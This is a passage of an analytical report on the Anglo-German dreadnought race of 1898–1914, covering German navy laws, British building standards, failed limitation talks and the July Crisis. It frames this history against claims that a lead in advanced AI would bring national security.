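# Britain's Victory in the Naval Race, the War of 1914, and the Claim That a Lead in AI Brings Security

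## The naval race and the two questions it raises

The Anglo-German naval race was a competition between the British and German empires to build battleships before the First World War. It grew out of a German law of 1898, peaked after 1908 and slowed from about 1912, when Germany shifted spending to its army. Britain kept its lead throughout. The historian Dirk Bönker, in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), judges that Britain had won almost as soon as the race began. By his count, Britain had 45 modern heavy warships built or under construction when it entered the war in August 1914, and Germany had 26.

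Britain won the naval race against Germany and then went to war with it in 1914. Bönker holds that the naval competition did not cause the decision for war, although it soured relations between the two countries for years beforehand and fed a panic among German elites about their place in the world.

### Dreadnoughts and capital ships

A battleship of the 1890s carried heavy guns of several sizes. Britain's Majestic class had four 12-inch guns, twelve 6-inch guns and some lighter ones, according to Hurd (1915), *The German Fleet*. This wartime British book is hostile to Germany but useful for its ship lists and translations of official texts. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in February 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns and otherwise only light weapons against torpedo boats. Battleships of this type became known as dreadnoughts. Big guns could now hit at ranges where medium guns were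 useless, which the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 had demonstrated, according to the magazine Reactor. A single calibre also made aiming easier, since every splash around the target came from the same kind of gun.

Navies soon added the battlecruiser, which had the same heavy guns but more speed and thinner armour. The two types together became known as "capital ships", as Weapons and Warfare notes, and contemporaries measured fleets by them. Only a capital ship could stand against another in a line of battle. Smaller vessels could scout, escort or raid, but they could not hold a stretch of sea against an enemy battle fleet. Capital ships were also easy to count because each was very expensive, took years to build and needed funding from a parliament that debated in public.

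Still, the count was a rough measure. It left out submarines and mines, and totals vary depending on whether they include ships on the slipway. It also treated all ships as equal, although British guns grew from 12 inches in 1906 to 15 inches in the class of 1913, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Lest we forget*.

Around 1898, Britain had 54 battleships to Germany's 14, according to Hurd's table. Few of those older ships could face a dreadnought, so the new type let Germany compete from a more equal start. But Britain had moved first, and by the time Germany's first dreadnought, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, Britain had five dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers in commission.

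### Why the sea mattered more to Britain

By 1900 about 58 per cent of the calories the British ate came from overseas. The army was small by continental standards, and much of it served abroad. An enemy who beat the fleet in home waters could starve the country or land troops in it, and Britain had no other defence of comparable strength. Since 1889 British governments had formally kept to a "two-power standard", a navy at least equal to the next two combined, with France and Russia in mind.

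Germany relied on its large army. It lay between France and Russia, which were allies, and no victory at sea could stop either of them from attacking by land. Losing the German fleet would not have brought a British army to Berlin either. In October 1902 Lord Selborne, who was the minister responsible for the British navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Cabinet that the new German fleet must be meant for a conflict with Britain. He reasoned that armies would settle any war between Germany and its neighbours, and that spending on ships left Germany weaker on land. Winston Churchill, who took over the same post in 1911, called the British navy a necessity and the German navy something more like a luxury.

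Germany had some reason to want a larger navy. Even Hurd conceded that its fleet of the late 1890s was too small for its growing trade and overseas interests. But protecting trade requires cruisers and distant bases, and Germany put most of its effort into battleships for the North Sea. Britain also had more at stake, which gave its governments a reason to keep paying after Germans had begun to ask whether their fleet was worth the cost.

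### The German Navy Laws, 1898–1908

In 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the Imperial Naval Office. Tirpitz wanted a building programme that the Reichstag, the German parliament, could not cut from year to year. He therefore asked it for a law fixing how many ships of each class the navy should have and at what age it should replace them. Once the Reichstag had agreed, its approval of the annual estimates was almost automatic, because rejecting them would have broken the law. The Reichstag passed three further measures by 1908.

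| Year | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 battleships, 8 armoured coast-defence ships, 12 large and 30 small cruisers; battleships replaced after 25 years |
| 1900 | 38 battleships, 14 large and 38 small cruisers |
| 1906 | Six more large cruisers; dreadnoughts and battlecruisers enter the programme, at three large ships a year |
| 1908 | Battleships replaced after 20 years; four capital ships a year for the next four years |

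The law of 1900 doubled the battle fleet. Early in 1899 Tirpitz had assured the Reichstag's budget committee that nobody intended to submit a new plan, but the government announced one later that year. Britain was by then at war with the Boers in South Africa. British warships stopped German mail steamers off the African coast, and the anger this caused in Germany helped the bill pass. The British could read the German timetable, but after 1900 they had little reason to believe that any version of it would be the last.

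The amendment of 1908 cut the legal life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, which increased the rate of shipbuilding without increasing the legal size of the fleet. By then the law provided for 38 battleships and 20 large cruisers, and the navy was replacing worn-out ships of both kinds with dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. Large cruisers already had a legal life of 20 years, so replacing them required one new ship a year. Replacing the battleships every 25 years required about one and a half more. With the shorter battleship life, the long-run average for both kinds together rose from about two and a half ships a year to nearly three.

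### The risk theory

The laws were meant to give Germany a fleet two-thirds as strong in capital ships as Britain's. This ratio came from the risk theory, part of which was in place before Tirpitz took office. *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations* cites a letter of February 1896 in which Tirpitz dismissed attacking British trade with cruisers, because Germany had no ports abroad and the British would quickly cut off and capture any German ships overseas. He concluded that Germany had to rely on its battle fleet and concentrate it in the North Sea.

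His officials developed the point four years later in a draft memorandum, German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900). They wrote that British trade was out of reach, but that Britain had a second weak spot because it had no army to defend the island if the home fleet were defeated. A German battle fleet able to fight the home fleet would threaten that weak spot and so make Germany safe from British attack. It did not need to be as large as the British fleet. The officials put it at one-third of British strength under the law of 1898 and at two-thirds under the new one. They expected that Britain would be unable to restore the gap, because of the high cost of replacing old ships and the difficulty of finding sailors, and that better training would make up for what Germany still lacked in tonnage.

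According to the official memorandum that accompanied the law of 1900, which Hurd prints in translation, the greatest naval power would not as a rule be able to bring its whole strength to bear on Germany. Even if it did and won, it would lose so many ships that the rest could no longer protect its position against other powers. A sensible adversary would therefore avoid a war that involved "such dangers as to imperil his position in the world". On Bönker's account, Tirpitz wanted the fleet both for safety and as a means of pressing Britain to accept Germany as an equal among the global empires.

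The reasoning was consistent, but its premises did not hold. Britain found the money and men to stay ahead, and brought battleships home from the Mediterranean and China. It also settled its disputes with France and Russia, which might otherwise have taken advantage of a British fleet crippled in the North Sea. Germany's leaders knew, too, that until their fleet was finished, it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. For years they worried about a surprise attack like the one on Copenhagen in 1807, when Britain disabled the Danish fleet.

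Historians disagree about how far Britain was racing too. According to Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016), scholars debate Germany's motive for challenging Britain but rarely dispute that it did so. On the British side, a long tradition treats the episode as the model of a modern naval arms race, while many recent historians of the Royal Navy see Germany as one worry among several. Bönker partly agrees with these recent historians. He finds that fear of France and Russia, limits on money and experiments with new technology shaped British building until well after 1906. So some of Britain's lead came from a navy it would have wanted even without the German challenge. From 1908, it is harder to doubt that British ministers were counting German ships.

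### The alliances in 1912

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance. France and Russia had been military allies since 1894. Britain was closer to France and Russia, but its agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 settled colonial disputes and did not oblige it to fight for either country. Its only formal alliance with another great power was with Japan, signed in 1902. In 1912 Britain and France began to coordinate where they stationed their fleets, but the German and French governments could still wonder whether Britain would join a war on the continent.

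Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, argues that Tirpitz's naval build-up encouraged Britain to settle with France and Russia. This probably overstates the build-up's role in the settlement of 1904, because German ships became the main concern in British planning only later. The argument fits the naval arrangements of 1912 better.

### Two meanings of security and three ways to end a race

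Both governments told the public that their fleets would prevent war, but "war broke out anyway", as the commentary in Pearls and Irritations notes. Britain's government said that naval superiority would avert war, and Germany's said that a fleet strong enough to pose a risk would deter it.

This history shows the difference between two meanings of "security." It can mean not having to fight, because no rival attacks and no quarrel elsewhere draws the country in. It can also mean not losing if the country does fight. Superior weapons may protect a country from defeat without keeping it at peace, and a government that has them may believe they do both. A weak country that nobody wants to attack lives in peace but would lose a war.

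An arms race can stop without war through concession, tacit restraint or agreement. In a concession, one side gives up trying to match its rival, without a treaty binding both. Under tacit restraint, each side holds back as long as the other does, without signing anything. In an agreement, both sides formally accept limits.

Suppose a German government cuts its yearly order from four capital ships to two. If it does so because it cannot afford four, whatever Britain builds, it has conceded. If it would return to four as soon as Britain sped up, and Britain is holding back on the same terms, the two are practising tacit restraint. If both have signed up to a ratio, they have an agreement. The shipyards might build the same number of ships in all three cases, so only evidence of what each government intended and what it told the other can distinguish them. The difference affects how long the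 calm lasts, because a government that has merely conceded is free to start building again when its finances recover. Even if the race ends peacefully in one of these ways, it covered only one kind of weapon, and the governments may still go to war over something else.

### The questions about AI

Two claims about competition in advanced AI raise the same issues. One is that a decisive lead would make its holder secure. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, for instance, predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, would give a decisive military advantage. The other is that such a race will end when one side gives up rather than by agreement. This claim gets some support from RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), in which contributors argue that traditional arms control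 is ill-suited to AGI, AI that roughly matches human abilities.

Prasad and Welch's *AI Race* is the closest attempt to apply the dreadnought race to AI. They describe both contests as "indefinite" races, with no finish line and no victory safe from later reversal by a rival, and conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China throughout. They do not ask why staying ahead failed to keep Britain out of war. Their figures for 1908, four German dreadnoughts and two British, are also misleading because they count only that year's orders. Britain then had twelve capital ships built or under construction and Germany had ten, according to Weapons and Warfare.

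Phillip Karber's foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023) states outright that Britain won the battleship competition and war still came, but Karber is writing about great-power rivalry in general. Bellin writes about the American and Chinese navies, and the commentary in Pearls and Irritations is about AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, using the American atomic monopoly of 1945–1949 as his historical example. He warns that China may be tempted to act before an American lead can hurt it, and he calls for arms control.

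None of these writers fully applies the British case to AI. This report's argument draws on historians of 1914, theorists of war and writers on AI, none of whom has endorsed all of it.

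## How Germany gave up the dreadnought race, 1908–1914

Germany ordered four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911, its fastest rate. It ordered two in 1912 and three in 1913, and planned two for 1914. Britain had cut its orders to two in 1908, but it ordered eight in 1909 and then four or five a year until the war.

### The building programmes

The table lists ships by the year in which each parliament approved them, because work on them began months later. An MP described the usual timetable in a March 1912 debate (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13 Progress*). The German parliament approved ships in March or April, the yards received their orders about July, and they laid the keels about six months later. The British Parliament approved ships in June or July, the Admiralty ordered them in November or December, and the yards began work a couple of months later. Both navies therefore laid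 down a given year's ships at about the same time.

| Programme year | British ships | German ships | Running total, Britain to Germany | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 to 0 | – |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 7 to 2 | 3.5 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 10 to 5 | 2.0 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 12 to 9 | 1.3 |
| 1909 | 10 | 4 | 22 to 13 | 1.7 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 | 27 to 17 | 1.6 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 32 to 21 | 1.5 |
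| 1912 | 5 | 2 | 37 to 23 | 1.6 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 42 to 26 | 1.6 |
| 1914 (planned) | 4 | 2 | 46 to 28 | 1.6 |

Skold and the naval historian Maurer (2014) give most of the yearly figures, and the rest come from lists of the ships in each class. The British column includes two 1909 battlecruisers paid for by Australia and New Zealand and a 1912 battleship paid for by the Malay States. The German column leaves out the Blücher, a large 1906 cruiser whose guns were too light for a capital ship. Some tallies include it and so give Germany ten ships in 1908 instead of nine.

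Germany came closest in 1908, at nine ships to twelve. From 1909 onwards Britain always had at least three for every two German ones.

Historians agree that Germany had 26 ships built or building in August 1914, but they disagree about the British total. Bönker's figure of 45, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, probably consists of the 42 ships in the table plus three that British yards were building for Turkey and Chile and that Britain took over after the war began. A separate article on the arms race in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives only 37 British ships, or 1.4 to 1. That looks too low, because Seligmann, a historian of the Royal Navy, counts 32 British battleships ordered by the outbreak of war, and ten battlecruisers bring the total to 42.

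Ship for ship, the two navies were more evenly matched. British guns were usually bigger, but German ships tended to have thicker armour. According to the encyclopedia's article, the German navy also had better range finders and better training in long-range fire.

### The scare of 1909

Late in 1908 the British government received reports that Germany was building warships faster than its own naval law scheduled. In March 1909 the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Germany had already ordered four battleships from its 1909 programme. The Spectator (1909) explained that Germany might therefore have 17 dreadnoughts ready in April 1912 instead of 13. Part of the reason was harmless, since a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers. But Tirpitz hid the early contracts even from the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow. According to Skold,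 Tirpitz wanted Bülow to be able to tell the British truthfully that he knew nothing about them.

The Admiralty asked for six dreadnoughts. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, and Churchill, who was then in charge of trade, wanted only four. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, proposed building four at once and four more if the intelligence proved correct. Britain built all eight.

Germany had moved contracts forward but added no ships, and its orders stayed at four a year. Britain had therefore responded partly to a danger that never materialised, and the extra ships made up much of its later lead. Without the four conditional ships, Britain would have had 38 ships to Germany's 26 under the programmes up to 1913, a ratio of less than 1.5 to 1.

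### Why Germany ran short of money

Dreadnoughts were expensive and their price kept rising. A battlecruiser of the first British class cost about £1.75 million. By March 1913, according to Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement*, Churchill put the cost of work on a dreadnought at roughly £100,000 a month, or £3 million over two and a half years. Later that year he estimated that Britain would save £12 million by cancelling four ships and Germany £6 million by cancelling two, which is again £3 million a ship.

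The increase was harder on Germany than on Britain. By Skold's figures, HMS Dreadnought cost Britain only £181,000 more than an earlier battleship, whereas Tirpitz expected his new ships to cost twice as much as his old ones. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea, before the new ships could pass through it. Maurer finds that the German naval budget nearly doubled between 1908 and 1912, while Britain's grew by a little over 40 per cent from a much higher starting point.

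The German Empire was a federation whose member states kept the income tax. The central government relied mainly on customs duties and consumption taxes, and borrowed to cover the rest of its spending. Its debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. 1914-1918-online reports that it borrowed the money for half of its new dreadnoughts.

In 1909 Bülow's government tried to fix this with a finance reform that included a tax on inheritances. Prussia's landowning nobility, normally the monarchy's firmest supporters, had never cared much for the fleet and did not want to pay for it out of their estates. The Reichstag rejected the inheritance tax and instead raised duties on goods such as beer, spirits and tobacco. Bülow lost his post that summer. His successor was Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, a civil servant who preferred a settlement with Britain to more battleships.

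Britain had a similar quarrel in the same year, with the opposite result. Lloyd George's People's Budget of April 1909 raised taxes on high incomes and on land to pay for both old-age pensions and dreadnoughts. The House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, rejected it in November. The government called an election, stayed in office with the help of Irish members, and got the budget through in April 1910. When Churchill presented the naval estimates two years later, he claimed that the budget of 1909 had paid for more armaments without any new tax or loan, according to *The Naval Race*, a press cable of March 1912. He added that Germany had not yet felt the full weight of maintaining a huge navy year after year, but soon would.

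Some running costs favoured Germany. The Royal Navy depended on well-paid volunteers who served for many years, while Germany manned its ships with conscripts. Tirpitz hoped that Britain would run out of crews by about 1918 or 1919.

The defeat of the inheritance tax did not slow German building straight away, because the law of 1908 had already set construction at four ships a year up to 1911 and the government could borrow to pay for them. The shortage of money began to matter when Tirpitz needed a new law.

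### The Haldane mission, February 1912

Britain tried to prevent that law by negotiation. Richard Haldane, the war minister, visited Berlin on 8 and 9 February 1912. His government wanted Germany to add nothing to its existing programme and, if possible, to slow it down. In return it offered help with German colonial ambitions and a mutual promise not to join in aggression. Bethmann Hollweg wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a war on the continent. Tirpitz offered only to start the first of his extra ships in 1913 rather than 1912.

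The talks failed on both points. Asquith concluded that Germany would accept nothing less than British neutrality, which he called "a promise we cannot give" because it would have let Germany defeat France while Britain looked on. Britain also had little reason to make concessions for a superiority at sea that it could keep by building. Bönker thinks the talks could not have succeeded, since neither government would sign anything that left it worse off and Tirpitz could block a compromise.

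Britain and Germany could each have checked that the other was keeping to an agreement to limit their navies. Keefer (2011), in *Great Britain and naval arms control*, points out that battleships took years to build and that naval attachés, the officers each country posted to the other's capital, could see them being built. He finds that international law already offered workable ways to limit navies, so the failure to reach an agreement must have had other causes.

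### The Novelle of 1912

The Reichstag passed the new amendment, or Novelle, in the spring of 1912. It added three capital ships, bringing the total set by law to 61. On its face this was an escalation, and it is the main objection to the claim that Germany had given up the race by 1912.

The 1908 law, however, had already scheduled a fall from four ships a year to two in 1912. Tirpitz had counted on a further amendment to keep the rate up, but according to Skold, he had to give up a battlecruiser and accept three ships in one year and two in the next to get it passed. Even so, the treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned rather than agree to more naval spending, and his successor was just as opposed to it.

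Churchill told the Commons in July 1912 that the law's main feature was a larger force ready for battle all year round, rather than the new ships (Hansard, *Additional Number of Men and Boys*). Germany was to keep a third squadron of eight battleships fully crewed and available at once.

The German law forced up British spending. In March 1913 Churchill explained that the navy was doing less work on capital ships than in 1911–12, yet its estimates were far higher. The first reason he gave was the decision to keep more ships in full commission in response to the law. Germany was therefore competing less in construction but more in readiness, and a count of new ships shows only the change in construction.

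### The army bills of 1912 and 1913

Two army bills did more to hold back the German navy than any British proposal. According to 1914-1918-online, the army's peacetime strength rose from about 613,000 men in 1911 to 646,000 in 1912 and 811,000 in 1914. Its spending rose from £46.9 million in 1911 to £52.1 million in 1912 and £78.3 million in 1913. The 1913 increase alone was larger than the entire naval budget.

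| Spending, £ million | 1904 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| German army | 36.6 | 78.3 |
| German navy | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| British army | 29.2 | 28.3 |
| British navy | 36.8 | 48.8 |

The German navy received about 23 per cent of combined army and navy spending in both 1904 and 1913, while the British navy's share rose from 56 to 63 per cent. Germany spent considerably more on its armed forces than Britain did, but it had to pay for a large army first. Britain could keep its army under 200,000 men and spend the money on its navy.

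Germany's shipbuilding budget fell by 15 per cent after 1911. By 1913 shipbuilding took £11.4 million of the navy's £23.8 million, and the rest went on costs such as crews, fuel and upkeep.

Germany gave up the race partly because the army came to seem more urgent, not only because it could not afford more ships. The Reichstag had refused to tax inheritances when the fleet was the great new expense, but four years later, in 1913–14, it agreed to the first national taxes on wealth as the army grew. France and Russia were rearming, the crisis over Morocco in 1911 had ended badly for Germany, and the Balkan Wars of 1912–1913 made a land war seem closer. A new pressure group, the Army League, campaigned for more men from 1912. Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag, in effect, that the navy could not have unlimited resources while there was more urgent work on the continent.

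The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, became the largest party in the Reichstag after the election of January 1912. Their leader, August Bebel, had been in touch with the British Foreign Office for some time and had urged Britain to keep building, because he feared that the Kaiser might be tempted into a war if Britain slackened.

### The 60 per cent standard

On 18 March 1912 Churchill told the House of Commons that Britain would drop the old two-power standard and instead aim for a 60 per cent lead over Germany alone in ships of the dreadnought type. The Admiralty had worked to a similar figure since 1910, when it expected Germany to have 24 dreadnoughts and planned for Britain to have 38.

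The Spectator (1912) summarised the conditions Churchill attached to the standard. He based it on the German Navy Law as it stood before the new amendment. He also relied on Britain's large advantage in older battleships, which would shrink as those ships wore out, so 60 per cent could not be enough for ever. He argued against building any ship before the navy needed it, because a ship had lost nearly three years of its useful life by the time it was finished.

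Churchill had a harsher rule for ships beyond the existing law. Britain would lay down two for every one that Germany added. For 1913, Britain had planned to build three ships against Germany's two. The amendment gave Germany a third, so Britain added two more, for a total of five.

MPs kept asking whether the navy was meeting the standard. In June 1912 Churchill assured them that his programme would maintain the 60 per cent lead (Hansard, 1912), and on 10 February 1913 he confirmed that Britain would have that lead in completed ships at the end of March (Hansard, 1913). The table shows a similar lead in ships ordered, with 42 British and 26 German ships in the programmes up to 1913, a difference of 62 per cent.

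### Tirpitz and the ratio of sixteen to ten

In a speech to the Reichstag's budget committee on 6 February 1913, Tirpitz referred to a ratio of sixteen ships to ten, a lead of 60 per cent. The date comes from a typescript of the speech among Churchill's papers at the Churchill Archives Centre (1913).

The committee met in private, so the public learned of the speech from short press reports. *The German Navy* (1913), a cable printed in New Zealand's Rangitikei Advocate, quoted Tirpitz as saying that a ratio of ten to sixteen "would be acceptable for the next few years" and that his department would not object. The New York Times' *Germany Accepts British Fleet Ratio* (1913) called the speech a triumph for Churchill. It also quoted a Berlin newspaper with official connections as saying that Tirpitz would welcome a "sensible agreement" on the strength of the two navies.

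The newspaper was more careful two weeks later, after the committee's official summary had come out. It headlined its new report *British Navy Ratio Not Quite Germany's* (1913), but still said that relations had improved and that the first accounts had understated the importance of Tirpitz's remarks. In London, members of Parliament were already asking what the speech meant. One question, recorded in Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany*, was whether the government had any information, official or otherwise, that sixteen to ten now counted as a satisfactory standard.

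Tirpitz had promised very little. He was speaking to a committee of the German parliament, no treaty was under negotiation, and he limited his statement to the next few years. He withdrew none of the ships in the Navy Law. Britain had promised nothing in return, and one London newspaper argued that Churchill had already qualified the 60 per cent margin so heavily that it no longer described what Britain would build.

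The ratio of ten to sixteen was also only a small concession for Germany. The risk theory had called for a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's, or ten to fifteen. Ten to sixteen reduced the German share from about 67 per cent of British strength to 62.5, and Tirpitz could accept this and still believe that his fleet would make Britain hesitate.

Tirpitz may have accepted the ratio to hold Britain to a standard that would one day be too expensive. German law now provided for 61 capital ships, and Britain would have needed about 98 to keep a 60 per cent lead over all of them. According to Seligmann, Tirpitz had originally made a similar calculation. If Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, which Tirpitz thought it could not afford.

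Even so, the speech was a change. For years the German navy had treated any British claim to a fixed superiority as an insult, and its chief was now prepared to accept one.

### Churchill's offers of a naval holiday

Churchill also proposed a "naval holiday," in which both countries would stop building for a year. He first made the offer in his speech of March 1912. If Germany dropped the three ships it was expected to start in 1913, Britain would drop its five. In March 1913, and again that October, he offered to cancel four British ships of the 1914 programme if Germany gave up two.

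The offer would have left the balance almost unchanged. Without the programme of 1913, Britain would have led by 37 to 23 instead of 42 to 26, still a margin of about 60 per cent. But Germany refused every time. The Kaiser replied in 1912 that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In February 1914 Tirpitz told the budget committee that he had only read of the latest proposal in the newspapers, and that Germany would turn it down even if Britain made it formally.

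Maurer attributes the refusals largely to politics inside Germany. A year without orders would have put shipyard workers out of work and encouraged those in the Reichstag and the government who wanted a smaller fleet. Tirpitz admitted in 1913 that the mood in the Reichstag was "not now so unfavorable" to a holiday. Germany also wanted a political understanding with Britain before any limits on ships.

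Historians disagree about whether Churchill meant his offer of a naval holiday. Maurer believes he did, and cites the German ambassador in London, who reported that Churchill was serious about the plan and thought it could work. Bönker regards the offer as pure propaganda. Skold suspects that Churchill wanted to divide the German leadership, and notes that one version of the plan would have let British dominions such as Canada keep building. Churchill also had domestic reasons for making the offer. Many Liberals hated spending money on battleships, but a German refusal made it easier for them to vote for more, so he would probably have been glad of either answer.

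### Whether Germany had conceded by 1912

Germany gave way by stages between 1912 and the spring of 1914, so the claim that it "conceded by 1912" dates this too early. In 1912 Germany increased the fleet size set by law, brought more ships into commission and refused two British offers to limit building, though Tirpitz did not get the higher rate of construction he had wanted. The shift of money to the army became overwhelming only in 1913, and Tirpitz stopped asking for more ships only in 1914.

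Bönker thinks that Britain won almost at once and that clear-headed people in both countries could see it at the time. He is talking about resources, and he seems right about those. Once Britain had ordered its eight ships and found the taxes to pay for them, Germany never got near it again. The result was harder to foresee in 1908, when Britain led by twelve ships to nine and the People's Budget was still to come. Anyone who called the race over then was relying on British politics as much as on British wealth.

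Bönker himself writes that German navy leaders struggled until 1914 to "declare a lost arms race lost". Tirpitz came close to admitting defeat in October 1913, when he feared that Britain's lead and the shift of funds to the army would mean his whole fleet policy had been in vain. But according to the biographer quoted by 1914-1918-online, he went on to say that Germany might have to take its chances in a war.

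The Kaiser was even further from giving up, and in the spring of 1914 he pressed for another naval law. This time Tirpitz opposed it. Skold attributes this to a lack of money and votes, while Maurer emphasises Tirpitz's belief that more German ships would only help Churchill to keep Britain ahead. The two reasons are compatible, but they lead to different views of how the race ended.

### How much the race mattered to British policy

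Some historians of the Royal Navy doubt that there was much of a race to concede. According to Seligmann, who rejects their case, they argue that the Admiralty under Admiral John Fisher worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. France and Russia had invested in fast armoured cruisers that could attack British trade all over the world, while Germany had a battle fleet that the Royal Navy could confine to the North Sea. On this view, Fisher planned to do away with battleships and to protect the home islands with torpedo craft and the oceans with battlecruisers. The German fleet did not much trouble the Admiralty, these historians argue, but it was happy to use the public's alarm to get money from the Treasury.

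Seligmann replies that the Russian fleet had been sunk by the end of 1905, and that naval intelligence had been writing about the German danger since the start of the century. Britain's defended harbours faced France, while much of its east coast was barely protected and lay closer to German bases than to British ones. Above all, he argues, it is hard to explain why the Admiralty ordered 32 battleships and stationed them all against Germany if it wanted torpedo craft and battlecruisers instead.

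Seligmann is a party to this dispute and is too quick to call the other side discredited. Fisher did have these ideas, and Churchill did use submarines to help defend the Mediterranean so that battleships could come home. But the sceptics' case is hard to sustain for the last years of the race. By 1912 a minister was telling Parliament that the size of the British battle fleet depended on the number of German ships, and he changed the programme when that number changed.

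### Concession or tacit restraint

Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, argues that both sides held back, rather than Germany simply dropping back. He compares the rivalry after 1912 to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to build regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. One way out is tit-for-tat, in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Maurer argues that Churchill used a modified version of this strategy, and that leaders in both countries came to see that they gained from holding back.

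The British half of this account fits the record well. Churchill announced his rule in advance, raised the programme when Germany added a ship, and otherwise kept it unchanged. In March 1913 he reported that nothing in the past year had led him to alter the numbers he gave in 1912, according to The Spectator (1913). Tirpitz's reasoning in the spring of 1914 also fits, if he refused a new navy law because he expected Britain to respond to it.

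The case for German restraint is weaker. Germany turned down every offer to make the restraint explicit. It spent its money on the army mainly because of France and Russia, and would probably have done so whatever Churchill had promised. Britain was not holding back very much either. For 1912 to 1914, the British government ordered or planned 13 ships of its own against Germany's 7, well above its standard of 60 per cent more than Germany.

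Germany's retreat was mostly a concession rather than tacit restraint. If it had been tacit restraint, Germany would have gone back to four ships a year had Britain built faster. By 1913 it had neither the funds nor the Reichstag majority to do so. Britain's threat to build two ships for every one Germany added then gave Tirpitz a further reason not to start again.

According to Skold, Tirpitz thought in 1914 that another Navy Law might become possible later, because the German economy was growing faster than the British one.

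## Why war came in 1914 despite Britain's naval lead

In 1914 Tirpitz could still hope that the German navy's position would improve with time, but Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the army's General Staff, expected Germany's position on land to worsen. In early June, according to historian Eric Dorn Brose's article on the arms race in 1914-1918-online, Moltke said that the army was ready for war, and "the sooner, the better for us". By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

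Britain's lead at sea did not prevent war, for four reasons. The war began over the Balkans and the balance between armies, which battleships could not decide. German generals feared the growth of the Russian army and wanted any war to come before about 1917. They planned to win quickly, before a blockade could hurt them. The German government was also not sure that Britain would fight.

### The July Crisis

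On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Serbian officers had helped the assassins. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars, and the government in Vienna feared its appeal to the empire's own Serbs and other Slavs. Austria-Hungary wanted to use the murder to crush Serbia, but Russia might come to Serbia's defence, so it first asked Germany for support. On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg promised to stand by Austria-Hungary whatever it decided to do. This promise became known as the "blank cheque".

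German leaders hardly considered the British fleet in July 1914. The Kaiser asked his war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, whether the army was ready, and Falkenhayn said it was. Tirpitz was on holiday in Switzerland. The German government hoped that Austria-Hungary could beat Serbia while Russia stood aside. Russia had backed down in 1909 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia the year before.

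In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a paper on why states fight when fighting is costly, Fearon (1995) notes that the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had a reason to make such threats whether it meant them or not, so they changed few minds in Berlin.

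Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, declared war on 28 July and began shelling Belgrade the next day. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had proposed a conference of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but Germany turned it down.

On the evening of 29 July Bethmann Hollweg tried to secure British neutrality. He told the British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, that Germany would take no French territory in Europe if it won, but he would not promise the same for French colonies. He also offered to respect Belgium's integrity, provided that Belgium did not side against Germany, according to *A Popular History of The Great War*. The offer showed that Germany was planning to attack France and might go through Belgium to do it. Grey refused the next day, writing in a telegram printed in *Great Britain and the War* that Britain could not "for a moment entertain" a proposal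 to stand by while Germany took French colonies and beat France.

Earlier on 29 July, Grey had warned the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, not to assume from their friendly conversations that Britain would stand aside. In his own account, *Prince Lichownowsky's* [sic] *Reply to Sir Edward Grey*, Lichnowsky calls this Grey's "famous warning" and says he had always told Berlin to expect British opposition in a war with France.

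His report of the warning reached Bethmann Hollweg just after the chancellor had made his offer to Goschen. In the early hours of 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna by telegram to accept mediation. This was the clearest effect that the prospect of fighting Britain had on German policy during the crisis. The telegram came too late. Austria-Hungary was already at war and gave no clear answer, and Russia ordered the mobilisation of its whole army that afternoon. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

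That day, British neutrality briefly seemed possible again. Grey told the Commons later that month that he had heard Germany might stay out of a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and leave France alone, if Britain stayed neutral and kept France neutral too (Hansard, 1914). He had replied that he was sure he could arrange it. It was a misunderstanding, but for a few hours the Kaiser believed that Britain and France would both stay out, and he told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that he could not improvise a new plan for a million men.

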